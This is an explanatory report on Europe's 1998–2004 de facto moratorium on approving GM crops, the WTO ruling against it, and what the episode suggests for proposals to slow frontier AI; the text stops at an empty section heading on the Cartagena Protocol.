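# Can Precautionary Regulation Stall a Technology Across Borders? Europe's GM Crop Moratorium and Proposals to Slow Frontier AI

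## What is precautionary regulation, and what would it mean to stall a technology?

Precautionary regulation holds a product back until its maker has shown that it is safe, even if nobody has proved that it does harm. The European Union's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops is a well-known example. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, and European farmers still grow very few, while farmers in North and South America plant them on a large scale. The episode bears on whether cautious rules in some countries can hold up a technology that other countries want, a question that has recently returned in arguments about slowing artificial intelligence (AI).

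### GM crops

A GM crop is one whose DNA scientists have changed by genetic engineering, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. The EU's legal definition is broader and covers any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark, 2025), a student thesis from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, presents this definition alongside the American one.

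Two traits, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, dominate the market. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive weedkillers such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant "Bt" crops carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins poisonous to certain pests. Seed companies introduced both traits in major field crops in 1996, and many seeds now combine them. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, American farmers sowed 96 percent of their soybean area with herbicide-tolerant seed and 87 percent of their maize area with Bt seed in 2025.

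GM crops covered a record 216 million hectares worldwide in 2025, according to the consultancy AgbioInvestor, as reported in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of the technology, reports that four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola) make up 99.2 percent of that area and that four countries (Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada) have 85.2 percent of it.

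### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle behind Europe's rules goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in German environmental policy of the 1970s. The principle has weak and strong forms, and people on both sides of the GM debate often switch between them without saying so.

The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ...". Under the strong form in the Wingspread Declaration, the proponent of a risky activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas). Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle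 (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They would forbid any action with a suspected risk of severe harm to health or the environment at large until there is "scientific near-certainty about its safety".

EU law is closer to the weak form, at least on paper. Under Article 7 of the General Food Law, reproduced in Purnhagen and Wesseler's *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, authorities first assess the available information. If they identify a possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty persists, they may adopt "provisional risk management measures" while they wait for better evidence. These measures are optional and temporary. The approval procedure for GM crops is more demanding than Article 7 suggests, since a company must submit a dossier on the plant's genetics, composition, toxicity and allergenicity before it may sell anything. But the United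 States and Canada also make developers satisfy regulators before a GM product reaches the market, though their rules don't name the precautionary principle. The transatlantic difference is therefore more a matter of degree than the slogans imply.

There is an economic argument for waiting, and it shows fairly exactly what the disagreement is about. Purnhagen and Wesseler, a lawyer and an economist, present it as a choice over two periods. A government can approve a product now, at a one-off social cost *I*, and collect a benefit *B₀* in the current period. In the next period the benefit will turn out to be high, with probability *q*, or low, at a level *L* that may be an outright loss. Approval now commits society to whichever comes. A government that waits forgoes the current benefit but sees the outcome first, and approves only if the news is good. With a discount factor *β* for future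 sums, waiting is the better choice when

*L* < [*I*(1 − *qβ*) − *B₀*] / [(1 − *q*)*β*]

The size of the high benefit does not appear in the formula, a result economists call the "bad news principle". Suppose the cost is 10, the current benefit is 12, the odds are even and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is then better than immediate approval if the bad outcome is a loss of more than about 14. If the loss is 20, waiting is worth 2.5 more, whether the good outcome would bring 30 or 60. The principle requires a commitment that the government cannot reverse and information that arrives in the meantime, because a halt during which nobody learns anything only forfeits benefits.

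Purnhagen and Wesseler think that GM crops fail the test. They argue that reports of irreversible harm remain speculative, whereas the benefits forgone can be measured. They cite one estimate that doing without GM sugar beet costs Europe over €170 million a year. On their figures, immediate approval is compatible with the precautionary principle. Taleb and colleagues instead treat GM organisms as a "ruin" problem, in which a whole system could fail and never recover. If the possible loss is unlimited, the inequality above always holds, however attractive the product. The formula cannot be used to determine whether GM crops could do unlimited harm, which is the
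 main point in dispute.

Critics also make a more general objection, listed by the OECD, that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits of forgone progress. The OECD also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's worry about a "paralysing effect".

### Rules about the method and rules about the product

Countries also differ in what brings a plant under the rules. In a process-based system, the special rules apply if the breeder used genetic engineering, while in a product-based system, regulators act on the characteristics of the finished plant, however the breeder made it.

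Canada has the clearest product-based system. According to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, Canadian inspectors assess a plant when some trait is at least 20 to 30 percent above or below the level in conventional varieties, whether the plant was made by ordinary crossbreeding or genetic engineering. The United States is usually called product-based too, with less justification. A 1986 federal framework assigned GM crops to existing agencies because their risks were judged to resemble those of earlier technologies. But developers must still notify the plant-health service of any plant they make by genetic engineering, which is a process-based trigger.

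The EU is the standard example of the process-based approach, though here too the product matters, because the method used to make a plant determines whether the GM rules apply, but regulators then assess the product itself. This has some odd results. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plant DNA, hoping for a useful one, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from GM authorisation because of their long record of safe use. Gene-edited crops, in which scientists alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, had no such exemption until the European Parliament adopted looser rules for some of them on 17 June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026).

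### What a rule can restrict

Governments separately regulate laboratory and greenhouse research on GM crops, outdoor field trials, commercial cultivation, imports of the harvest, and the sale of food made from it. A government may block any of these and allow the rest, so a statement such as "Europe banned GM crops" leaves unclear which activities were banned.

The EU has different rules for growing, importing and selling GM crops. Farmers there now grow only one approved GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, but the EU is one of the world's largest importers of GM soy and maize for animal feed. Products with more than 0.9 percent GM content can be sold if they are labelled, so shops decide whether to stock them and customers decide whether to buy them. Laboratory research can also continue where field planting does not. Galindo and Prtorić (2025) report in *How Italy's agri-business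 softened the country’s opposition to GMOs* that 200 GM rice plants left a Milan university laboratory in 2024 for the first such planting in an Italian field in nearly two decades.

Other countries restrict different activities. Chile lets farmers plant GM crops only to produce seed for export, but does not restrict imports of GM food or feed. Ecuador's constitution has declared the country free of GM crops and seeds since 2008, though scientists there may do research under certain conditions. Venezuela banned research as well as production and sale in 2015, but according to Plantae it buys GM soybeans and maize from Brazil, Argentina and the United States.

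### Stop, delay, relocation, redirection

To stall a technology is to prevent it from progressing for a long time. Restrictive rules can affect a technology in four ways, only some of which stall it.

| Outcome | Meaning | Measurements that would show it | What could produce the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody uses the technology | Planted area and field trials stay near zero for decades; companies file no new applications | Nobody wanted the product |
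| Delay | People use it later | Years between first approval or planting under strict rules and under lenient ones, followed by a rise in use | Slow breeding of varieties that suit local conditions |
| Relocation | People use it elsewhere | Trials, research spending or planted area fall in one place and rise in another; imports replace local production | Growth abroad that would have come anyway |
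| Redirection | Developers make different products | A change in the mix of crops, traits or breeding methods | New scientific opportunities or changed prices |

Which of these outcomes has occurred depends on the place and crop being considered. GM crops already cover 216 million hectares, so a worldwide stop is out of the question, but the technology could still be stopped in one country or for one crop. While a restriction lasts, a delay and a stop look the same. An observer can tell them apart only once use begins, or after so many years that the difference no longer matters in practice. Several outcomes can also occur together. For example, a company might abandon a European maize variety, move its trials to Brazil and put the money it saved into gene editing.

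Relocation matters most in judging whether rules work across borders. If every hectare that Europe kept free of GM maize were matched by an extra hectare in Argentina, European rules would have changed where the crop was grown but not how much. Showing that work relocated requires evidence both from the place it left and from the place it went. A fall in European field trials does not prove that the work moved, because the companies may have cancelled it.

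### The counterfactual problem

All of these measurements are hard to interpret because a rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. A region with strict rules and no GM crops might have had none under lenient rules either.

American data show how large this problem can be, because the federal rules there were the same for every farmer. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans went from 17 percent of the US soybean area in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001, while Bt maize went from about 8 percent of the maize area in 1997 to only 19 percent in 2000. The early Bt varieties worked only against one pest, the European corn borer. USDA attributes part of the later growth to new varieties that resist other insects, and adds that use of Bt maize may rise and fall with the severity of infestations. A European district with few corn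 borers would therefore have had little reason to pay for Bt seed, even if the law allowed it. Inf'OGM also reports that some of the minor GM crops that governments have authorised for commercial growing have never been planted.

Regulation can also have more effect than it appears to. When companies file no applications in Europe, they may seem uninterested when in fact they expected a refusal, and products that nobody developed do not appear in the statistics. Law and demand can also share a cause. Public hostility to GM food can push politicians towards strict rules and, separately, push supermarkets to drop the products, so strict rules and low use would be correlated even if the rules had no effect. Better evidence comes from comparisons where farming conditions are roughly constant, such as between neighbouring regions with the same pests but different laws, or within one region before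 and after a change in the law.

### Why the AI debate cites GM crops

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies train with enormous amounts of computing power. Some people want governments or the companies themselves to slow its development because they fear that such systems could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. A common reply is that if one company or country holds back, another will just take the lead. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) describes this as a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does".

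GM crops appeal to advocates of slowing AI because they seem to show that a profitable technology can be stopped. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists genetic modification of foods among technologies of substantial economic value whose progress or uptake is far slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that might do irreversible damage.

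Opponents cite the same history as a warning. *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that opposition to genetic engineering slowed farm innovations that could have helped with food security and climate change, and that AI could be slowed in the same way. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017), a Washington think tank, called for a rollback of "overly precautionary regulations" on GM crops and livestock. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicted that similar caution would limit the development and adoption of AI.

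Grace uses the case only to show that people can slow a valuable technology. She does not say that slowing GM foods was worthwhile, and she accepts that the caution in such cases may be excessive. Reason counts the slowdown as a loss. Both accept that it happened and attribute it to similar causes. Grace cites concern about safety or ethics, and the magazine cites opposition to genetic engineering. Grace offers her list as a guess, and Reason makes its claim in one sentence. Neither tries to separate the effect of law from that of weak demand, or asks how much of the lost activity went abroad.

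## How did Europe stop approving GM crops between 1998 and 2004?

The EU stopped approving GM crops after October 1998 because national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, stopped completing the steps that an approval required. The EU never passed a law suspending approvals. Directive 90/220, which governed the release of GM organisms until October 2002, still obliged the authorities to deal with every application they received.

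### The approval procedure

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC of 23 April 1990 on the deliberate release* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) required a company to first send a dossier to the authority of the member state where it planned to start selling its product. That authority had 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more data from the company, to reject the application or forward it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The Commission then sent the dossier to the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first country gave its consent and the product could be sold throughout the EU.

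If a country objected and the national authorities couldn't settle the matter between them, the decision moved to the EU level:

1. The Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of member-state representatives.
2. The committee voted by qualified majority. The 15 member states of the time shared 87 votes, weighted loosely by population, and a proposal needed 62. If it got them, the Commission adopted the decision.
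3. If it did not, the Commission had to send the proposal "without delay" to the Council, where national ministers voted under the same rule.
4. If the ministers had not acted after three months, the Commission adopted the proposal itself.

Because the threshold was a share of all the votes, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, and any group of countries with 26 votes could block a qualified majority. However, the directive stated that after three months of inaction the proposed measures "shall be adopted by the Commission", so a deadlock should have ended in approval.

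The approval procedure had two weak points. The directive set no deadline for the Commission to put its first draft to the committee, and after a favourable EU decision, the country that had first received the dossier still had to issue the written consent. The EU authorised 18 GM organisms under the directive, mostly after a qualified majority in the committee, according to a Commission fact sheet that Times Higher Education published as *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2002). In two of those cases, the member state concerned had still not carried out the decision by October 2002.

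### The declaration of June 1999

EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 June 1999 to agree a stricter replacement for the directive. Greece had announced that it would ask for a temporary ban on new GM crops (Coss 1999, in European Voice), and France wanted a formal moratorium. The ministers rejected the moratorium after about 20 hours of talks because Britain objected that it would be illegal, according to The Independent.

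Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg then issued their own declaration, which the Danish site eu.dk reproduces in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). They called on the Commission to propose full rules on labelling and traceability, meaning records that follow a GM product through the supply chain. Until such rules existed, they would act to suspend every new permit to grow or sell a GM product. The five countries had 30 votes (ten each for France and Italy, five for Greece, three for Denmark and two for Luxembourg), four more than they needed to block.

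Seven other governments (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) signed a milder-sounding statement that they intended not to authorise any GM product for sale until someone had shown that it harmed neither people nor the environment. This was a demanding test, close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text. Belgium and Austria later joined the blocking group, according to a chronology on the campaign site GMWatch, *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004).

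Neither statement had legal force. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the outcome "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", as Down To Earth reported in *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The moratorium was already happening in practice. Before the meeting, a Commission spokesman told The Independent that the aim was to underline current practice, which was that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

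### Why the Commission did not force the issue

Thirty votes could not have stopped a crop from being approved if the Commission had completed the procedure, and the Commission knew this. In 1999 it cited its "clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures set out in the directive", according to BioWorld. The environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, wrote to the governments behind the declaration to ask what they intended to do about applications they had submitted themselves, as edie reported in *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium*.

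But the Commission kept putting off the votes, for changing reasons. In June 1999 it put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might harm a butterfly. In March 2000 national representatives deferred a decision on three products, and the Commission said it would wait until later in the year to resubmit them, so that the companies could clarify their dossiers (Farmers Weekly, *GM moratorium set for six months* (2000)). That July, Reuters reported, the Commission called the moratorium illegal and proposed restarting approvals by writing the main points of the planned labelling and traceability rules into each new permit. Environment ministers meeting in Paris refused. According to BioWorld, the five governments now also wanted rules on liability for environmental damage, which their 1999 declaration had not mentioned.

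The Commission tried again to lift the moratorium in October 2001, this time offering companies' promises to follow the stricter rules before they took effect, as CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *Commission confirms moratorium on GMO approvals to be lifted*. A year later the ministers again declined to reconsider the moratorium, according to the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe in *Commission leaves GM moratorium decision to Member States* (2002).

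The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that later examined this period attributed the halt to acts or omissions by the five countries "and/or the European Commission", according to a summary on the legal database InforMEA. The approval procedure supports at least this finding. The governments could make an approval politically difficult, because the Commission would have had to adopt it alone against open opposition, but only the Commission could fail to take the final step.

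### National bans on approved crops

Governments could also act against a GM crop after it was approved. Article 16 of the directive let a member state provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to consider the product a risk. The Commission and the other governments then had three months to uphold or overturn the ban, using the same committee procedure.

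Governments began to use this safeguard clause in 1997. By October 2002, Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom had nine open cases between them, all concerning GM maize or oilseed rape. The EU's Scientific Committee on Plants had examined each case and concluded that the government's evidence did not justify its ban. Italy had a separate ban under the EU's 1997 regulation on novel foods.

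The bans stayed in place. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters in December 1999 that the EU was unlikely to take legal action soon against countries such as Austria. In a January 2004 strategy paper, printed by Times Higher Education as *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (2004), the Commission admitted that there was still no formal decision on any of the bans. It also conceded that it had no discretion to leave them undecided. The Commission may choose whether to sue a government for breaking EU law, but it has to bring a safeguard ban to a decision. So even if the Commission had forced an approval through in 2000, a hostile government could probably have kept the crop out of its own fields for years.

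### How far public opinion turned

Governments said they were responding to public concern, and opinion did move sharply. The figures usually cited come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which covered biotechnology in 1996 and November 1999. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and something to encourage. The researchers classed people as opponents if they found it useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want it encouraged.

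On this measure, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 53 percent in Britain. Some later accounts give 51 percent for Britain, but the table in Gaskell (2000), *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, gives 53. The table below shows opposition, derived from the support figures in a later Eurobarometer report, alongside each government's voting weight and conduct. The last column refers to the vote on Bt11 sweetcorn, the first product approved after the halt.

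| Country | Votes | Opposed 1996 (%) | Opposed 1999 (%) | Statement signed in June 1999 | Council vote, April 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 5 | 51 | 81 | Suspend approvals | Against |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 44 | 70 | Suspend approvals | Against |
| Austria | 4 | 69 | 70 | Proof of no harm first | Against |
| France | 10 | 46 | 65 | Suspend approvals | Against |
| Denmark | 3 | 57 | 65 | Suspend approvals | Against |
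| Sweden | 4 | 58 | 59 | Proof of no harm first | For |
| Belgium | 5 | 28 | 53 | Proof of no harm first | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 33 | 53 | Neither | For |
| Italy | 10 | 39 | 51 | Suspend approvals | For |
| Germany | 10 | 44 | 51 | Proof of no harm first | Abstained |
| Portugal | 5 | 28 | 45 | Neither | Against |
| Ireland | 3 | 27 | 44 | Neither | For |
| Finland | 3 | 23 | 31 | Proof of no harm first | For |
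| Spain | 8 | 20 | 30 | Proof of no harm first | Abstained |
| Netherlands | 5 | 22 | 25 | Proof of no harm first | For |

These percentages cover only what the researchers call the "decided public", the roughly half of the sample who answered all four questions and fitted one of three common patterns. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent of the decided public but only from 20 to 24 percent of all respondents. The larger change was in support, which fell from about 32 to 21 percent of all respondents as more people gave mixed or incomplete answers.

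Europeans expressed more hostility when surveys asked blunter questions. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey discussed in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny 2003), 71 percent of respondents agreed that they did not want GM food.

Four of the five governments that called for a suspension had electorates among the five most hostile in 1999, which suggests that public opinion mattered. But the correlation is loose, since Italians were no more opposed than Germans and slightly less opposed than the British, whose government resisted the moratorium.

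### What turned people and governments against GM food

Gaskell and Bonny both point to food scares. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. The first GM shipments arrived from the United States late that year. Bonny also cites the French scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood, which had already persuaded many people that officials would hide a health risk to protect an industry.

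The 1999 survey offers some support for this. In the decided public, 53 percent opposed GM food, 34 percent opposed GM crops and 13 percent opposed using genetic engineering to make medicines. People seem to have worried more about what they ate than about genetic engineering itself. But opposition in Britain, where BSE was worst, only equalled the EU average in 1999, which suggests that BSE was not the main cause. The decline also started too early. In Greece, Eurobarometer's index of optimism about biotechnology, the balance of optimists over pessimists, fell from 70 in 1991 to 47 in 1993, 22 in 1996 and −33 in 1999. BSE and the shipments probably sped up a change that was already under way.

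Another explanation is that GM food offered shoppers nothing they wanted. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* used Eurobarometer data to explore whether people rejected GM food more because it lacked benefits than because they feared its risks. This fits the fact that people accepted medicines even when they thought them risky. It also explains why reassurance about safety did so little to change their minds.

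The evidence that the press changed public opinion is weaker. Bonny, who read widely in the French media, found that journalists increasingly took up the opponents' arguments from 1997–98. Gaskell describes how coverage of Dolly, the cloned sheep announced in February 1997, shifted within three days from medical progress to eugenics and designer babies. Neither shows that people who saw more of this coverage changed their minds more, and editors may have been following their readers' opinions.

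Campaign groups had a more visible effect, at least in places. In France, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had allies in a farmers' union, the Confédération Paysanne, and in the anti-globalisation movement. Bonny notes that the issue also rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, which gave it a reason to keep campaigning. Greece had the largest rise in opposition of any member state, and Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign may account for the fall in support there, but this is only one country.

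Green parties turned some of this hostility into government policy. In June 1999 the environment ministers of France, Italy and Germany were all Greens, and the French minister, Dominique Voynet, was among those who pressed for liability rules. But Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg joined the declaration with no Greens in government, while Finland did not join despite having a Green environment minister. Green ministers may have helped bring in the 20 votes of France and Italy, which added to the ten held by the other three countries.

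Supermarkets acted separately from governments to remove GM ingredients from their own products. In Britain, a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that it would do so, and its larger rivals followed during 1998 and 1999. Gaskell attributes their decision to competition more than to any doubt about safety. The withdrawal was prompted by consumer suspicion, but it also increased that suspicion. Shoppers in his focus groups took it as an admission that the ingredients were unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

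British supermarkets removed GM ingredients while the government was arguing for approvals to continue. Much of the British market for GM food would therefore have disappeared for lack of demand even without a moratorium.

### What the EU did with the time

The economic argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. The EU spent most of the halt writing rules and learned little that changed its view of the crops. Its plant scientists gave opinions on 17 GM plants under the old directive and objected to one, which the company withdrew. That plant carried a gene for resistance to a medically important antibiotic.

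The replacement law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), took effect on 17 October 2002. It required a more detailed assessment of environmental risk, monitoring after a crop went on sale, information for the public and consultation of the EU's scientific committees. First approvals would last at most ten years. Ministers gained the power to reject a proposal by qualified majority. By January 2004 only six member states had written the directive into national law.

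In 2002 the General Food Law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a scientific agency separate from the Commission, to assess risks in food and feed. Two regulations of September 2003 then met the main demand of the 1999 declaration. Regulation 1829/2003 set up an EU procedure for authorising GM food and animal feed, with EFSA doing the scientific assessment. It also required labels on GM animal feed and on products such as highly refined oil from GM soybeans, which had been exempt because the earlier rules required a label only if laboratories could detect modified DNA or protein. Regulation 1830/2003 required each business in the supply chain to tell the next that a product was GM and to keep the records for five years.

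The new laws kept the voting procedure that had caused the deadlock. Approval still needed a qualified majority, and if ministers reached no such majority for or against, the decision still returned to the Commission. The five governments had wanted to "restore public and market confidence", but the Eurobarometer researchers concluded that the new regulations had done little to calm people's anxieties. Support for GM food rose in 11 of the 15 countries between 1999 and 2002, before the new labels applied, and then fell in 13 of the 15 by 2005.

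### Bt11 sweetcorn and the end of the halt

The first product approved after the moratorium began was an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt11. Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, had applied to the Dutch authorities in February 1999 to sell it as food. Dutch and EU scientists judged it as safe as ordinary maize, but in December 2003 the proposal to approve it received only 33 of the 87 votes in committee.

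This time the Commission decided in advance to approve Bt11 sweetcorn if ministers failed to reach a decision. The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought their WTO case, and the January 2004 strategy paper argued that the EU's defence depended on showing that its procedures worked. On 26 April ministers failed to decide, with 35 votes for, 29 against and 23 abstaining. These figures come from the country list in a press release carried by Times Higher Education, *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). The Commission approved the sweetcorn on 19 May.

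The opposition in that vote was almost exactly as large as the 30 votes behind the 1999 declaration, but it made no difference because the Commission was now willing to act alone. Denmark, Greece, France and Luxembourg voted against even though the labelling and traceability rules they had demanded had come into force eight days earlier, so they must have had other objections.

Sources disagree about how long the moratorium lasted because no law began or ended it, so each source dates it by different events. BioCentury, in *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), counts from April 1998, when the EU last approved a GM crop. The Commission counts from October 1998, when the EU approved GM carnations, the last GM organisms of any kind to be approved. The WTO (2006) panel found a moratorium from June 1999, the month of the declaration, to August 2003, but the end date is only when the WTO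 set up the panel. CORDIS, in *Commission give the green light to GM crop*, described the Bt11 decision as ending a six-year moratorium, while The Independent said five years. The American government maintained in USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) that a few approvals did not amount to lifting the moratorium. By then the Commission, which had called the moratorium illegal in 2000, was calling the claim that one existed "self-evidently untrue" (CORDIS, *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*).

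The Bt11 approval covered imports of fresh and canned sweetcorn for ten years. Europe had allowed imports of Bt11 grain for animal feed and processing since 1998, and an application to grow the maize was still pending. A week after the decision, Syngenta said it would not sell the sweetcorn in Europe for the time being, because food companies were reluctant to stock it, as Times Higher Education reported in *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004).

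## What did the World Trade Organization ruling change?

The ruling came too late to restart European approvals. The WTO published it on 29 September 2006, more than two years after the Commission approved Bt11 sweetcorn. The panel's three experts found that the EU had broken trade rules by leaving applications undecided and by letting national bans stand without adequate scientific support. They did not tell the EU to relax its approval rules, and in 2026 the United States was still complaining about delays.

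### The complaint

The United States and Canada opened the dispute on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later, according to the timeline in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. They objected to the general halt in approvals, the EU's failure to decide on 27 products, and nine national bans on products the EU had already approved. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed the bans, according to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006).

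WTO panels usually have six months to finish their work. This one reported three years after the WTO set it up, partly because the parties kept asking for more time and partly because the panel stopped to consult scientists.

The usual estimate of the damage to American trade is about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. This figure came from the American farm industry, which had an interest in a high number. Growers' lost income was presumably smaller than their lost exports to Europe, since they could have sold some of the maize elsewhere.

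The American government also told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research, according to Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a note for the United Nations trade and development agency.

### Whether there was a moratorium

The EU denied that a moratorium existed. It conceded that applications had been delayed, but attributed the delays to requests for more data and the drafting of new laws. It also argued that the WTO could not judge a mere practice with no formal or informal instrument behind it. American lawyers responded by citing a French government web page that explained to the public "What is the de facto moratorium on GMOs?", according to USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Second Meeting*.

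The panel sided with the complainants. It found that the moratorium covered every application pending in August 2003, although nobody had formally adopted it. If the panel had accepted the EU's argument, any government could have avoided WTO rules by not putting its decision in writing.

### Why the panel treated the halt as a matter of procedure

The complaint rested mainly on the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), the WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. Article 5.1 requires governments to base their health measures on a risk assessment. Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) require them to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

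The complainants wanted the panel to classify the moratorium itself as an "SPS measure", so that Article 5.1 would apply. The EU would then have needed a risk assessment covering GM products as a group, and the panel would have had to judge whether the evidence supported a general halt. Wüger, writing before the final report, expected this to draw the panel into the argument over whether GM products are safe.

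The panel avoided that argument. It classified the EU's approval procedures as SPS measures, but not the moratorium, which it regarded as a procedural choice to delay final decisions. According to InforMEA, the panel reasoned that the EU had not applied the moratorium to achieve its chosen level of health protection. Article 5.1 therefore did not apply to the moratorium, and the EU had to answer only for the delay.

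Law professor Sungjoon Cho criticised this step in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law. He thought the moratorium was arguably just one way of applying the approval laws, so the panel could have classified it as an SPS measure too. By declining to, the panel avoided a burdensome inquiry into the evidence.

The five governments behind the 1999 declaration had complained that the new directive did not respond adequately to risks to health and the environment. This looks like a health reason, which gives Cho some support. But Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to grant no more approvals until a stricter system was in place, and their description is closer to the panel's view.

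### When a delay is "undue"

The panel interpreted "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time. It gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length, and it allowed governments the time they reasonably needed to check a product against their requirements. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications. One of the three exceptions was a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. The panel found that the complainants had not sufficiently shown that this delay was unjustified.

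One of two possible justifications the panel considered for the general halt was that the old law was inadequate and the EU was still writing rules on labelling and traceability. The panel answered that rules the EU had not yet adopted were not EU requirements, and that the EU could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. The Commission itself had proposed much the same approach in 2000.

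The other possible excuse was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that governments may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". A government that lacks evidence must still decide an application, for instance by refusing it provisionally, rather than leave it open.

However, the EU would have struggled to defend formal rejections, because its own plant scientists had objected to almost none of the products. Leaving the applications undecided let it avoid giving scientific reasons that those scientists did not share.

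The finding of undue delay required the EU to finish its approval procedures but not to approve any product, as Lim and Lim (2006) point out in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing for the campaign group Third World Network. By the time of the ruling, many of the 27 products had already been withdrawn by companies or approved by the EU.

### The national bans

The panel applied the SPS Agreement's scientific requirements only to the national bans. It classified these as SPS measures, which needed a risk assessment under Article 5.1 unless they qualified for Article 5.7. Article 5.7, the agreement's closest provision to the precautionary principle, lets a government act provisionally where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", provided it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

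The EU argued that the same evidence might be sufficient for one government and insufficient for a more cautious one. The panel disagreed, finding that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow anyone to carry out a proper risk assessment. The EU's scientific committees had already assessed these products, so the evidence was sufficient and the EU could not rely on Article 5.7.

The six governments then had to satisfy Article 5.1, but they could not. The panel did not accept the studies they submitted as risk assessments, and the governments could not base a ban on the EU's own assessments, which favoured the products. The panel accepted that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion, but only if the opinion forms part of the risk assessment, and the EU had not identified such an opinion. All nine bans therefore broke the agreement.

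Oliva and Zarrilli thought that this reasoning could affect countries well beyond Europe. If one WTO member's assessment proves that the evidence is sufficient, other members might lose the right to ban the same product provisionally, however cautious they are. They also noted that the 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef by the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, seemed to give cautious governments more leeway. Nobody appealed in the GM case, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the panel's approach.

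### What the panel did not decide

The panel did not decide whether GM products are safe, or whether they are "like" conventional products under trade law. It also did not review the conclusions of the EU's scientific committees. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary on a trade-law blog, adds that the panel did not examine the EU's right to require approval before sale, or whether its product-by-product assessments were lawful. The complainants had not challenged either.

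The ruling therefore left strict approval rules unchanged. Lim and Lim concluded that the panel had "merely taken to task" the EU for not applying its own rules properly. That fairly describes the findings on the moratorium but understates those on the national bans, which the panel ruled against because the governments had no adequate risk assessment to support them.

### The precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol

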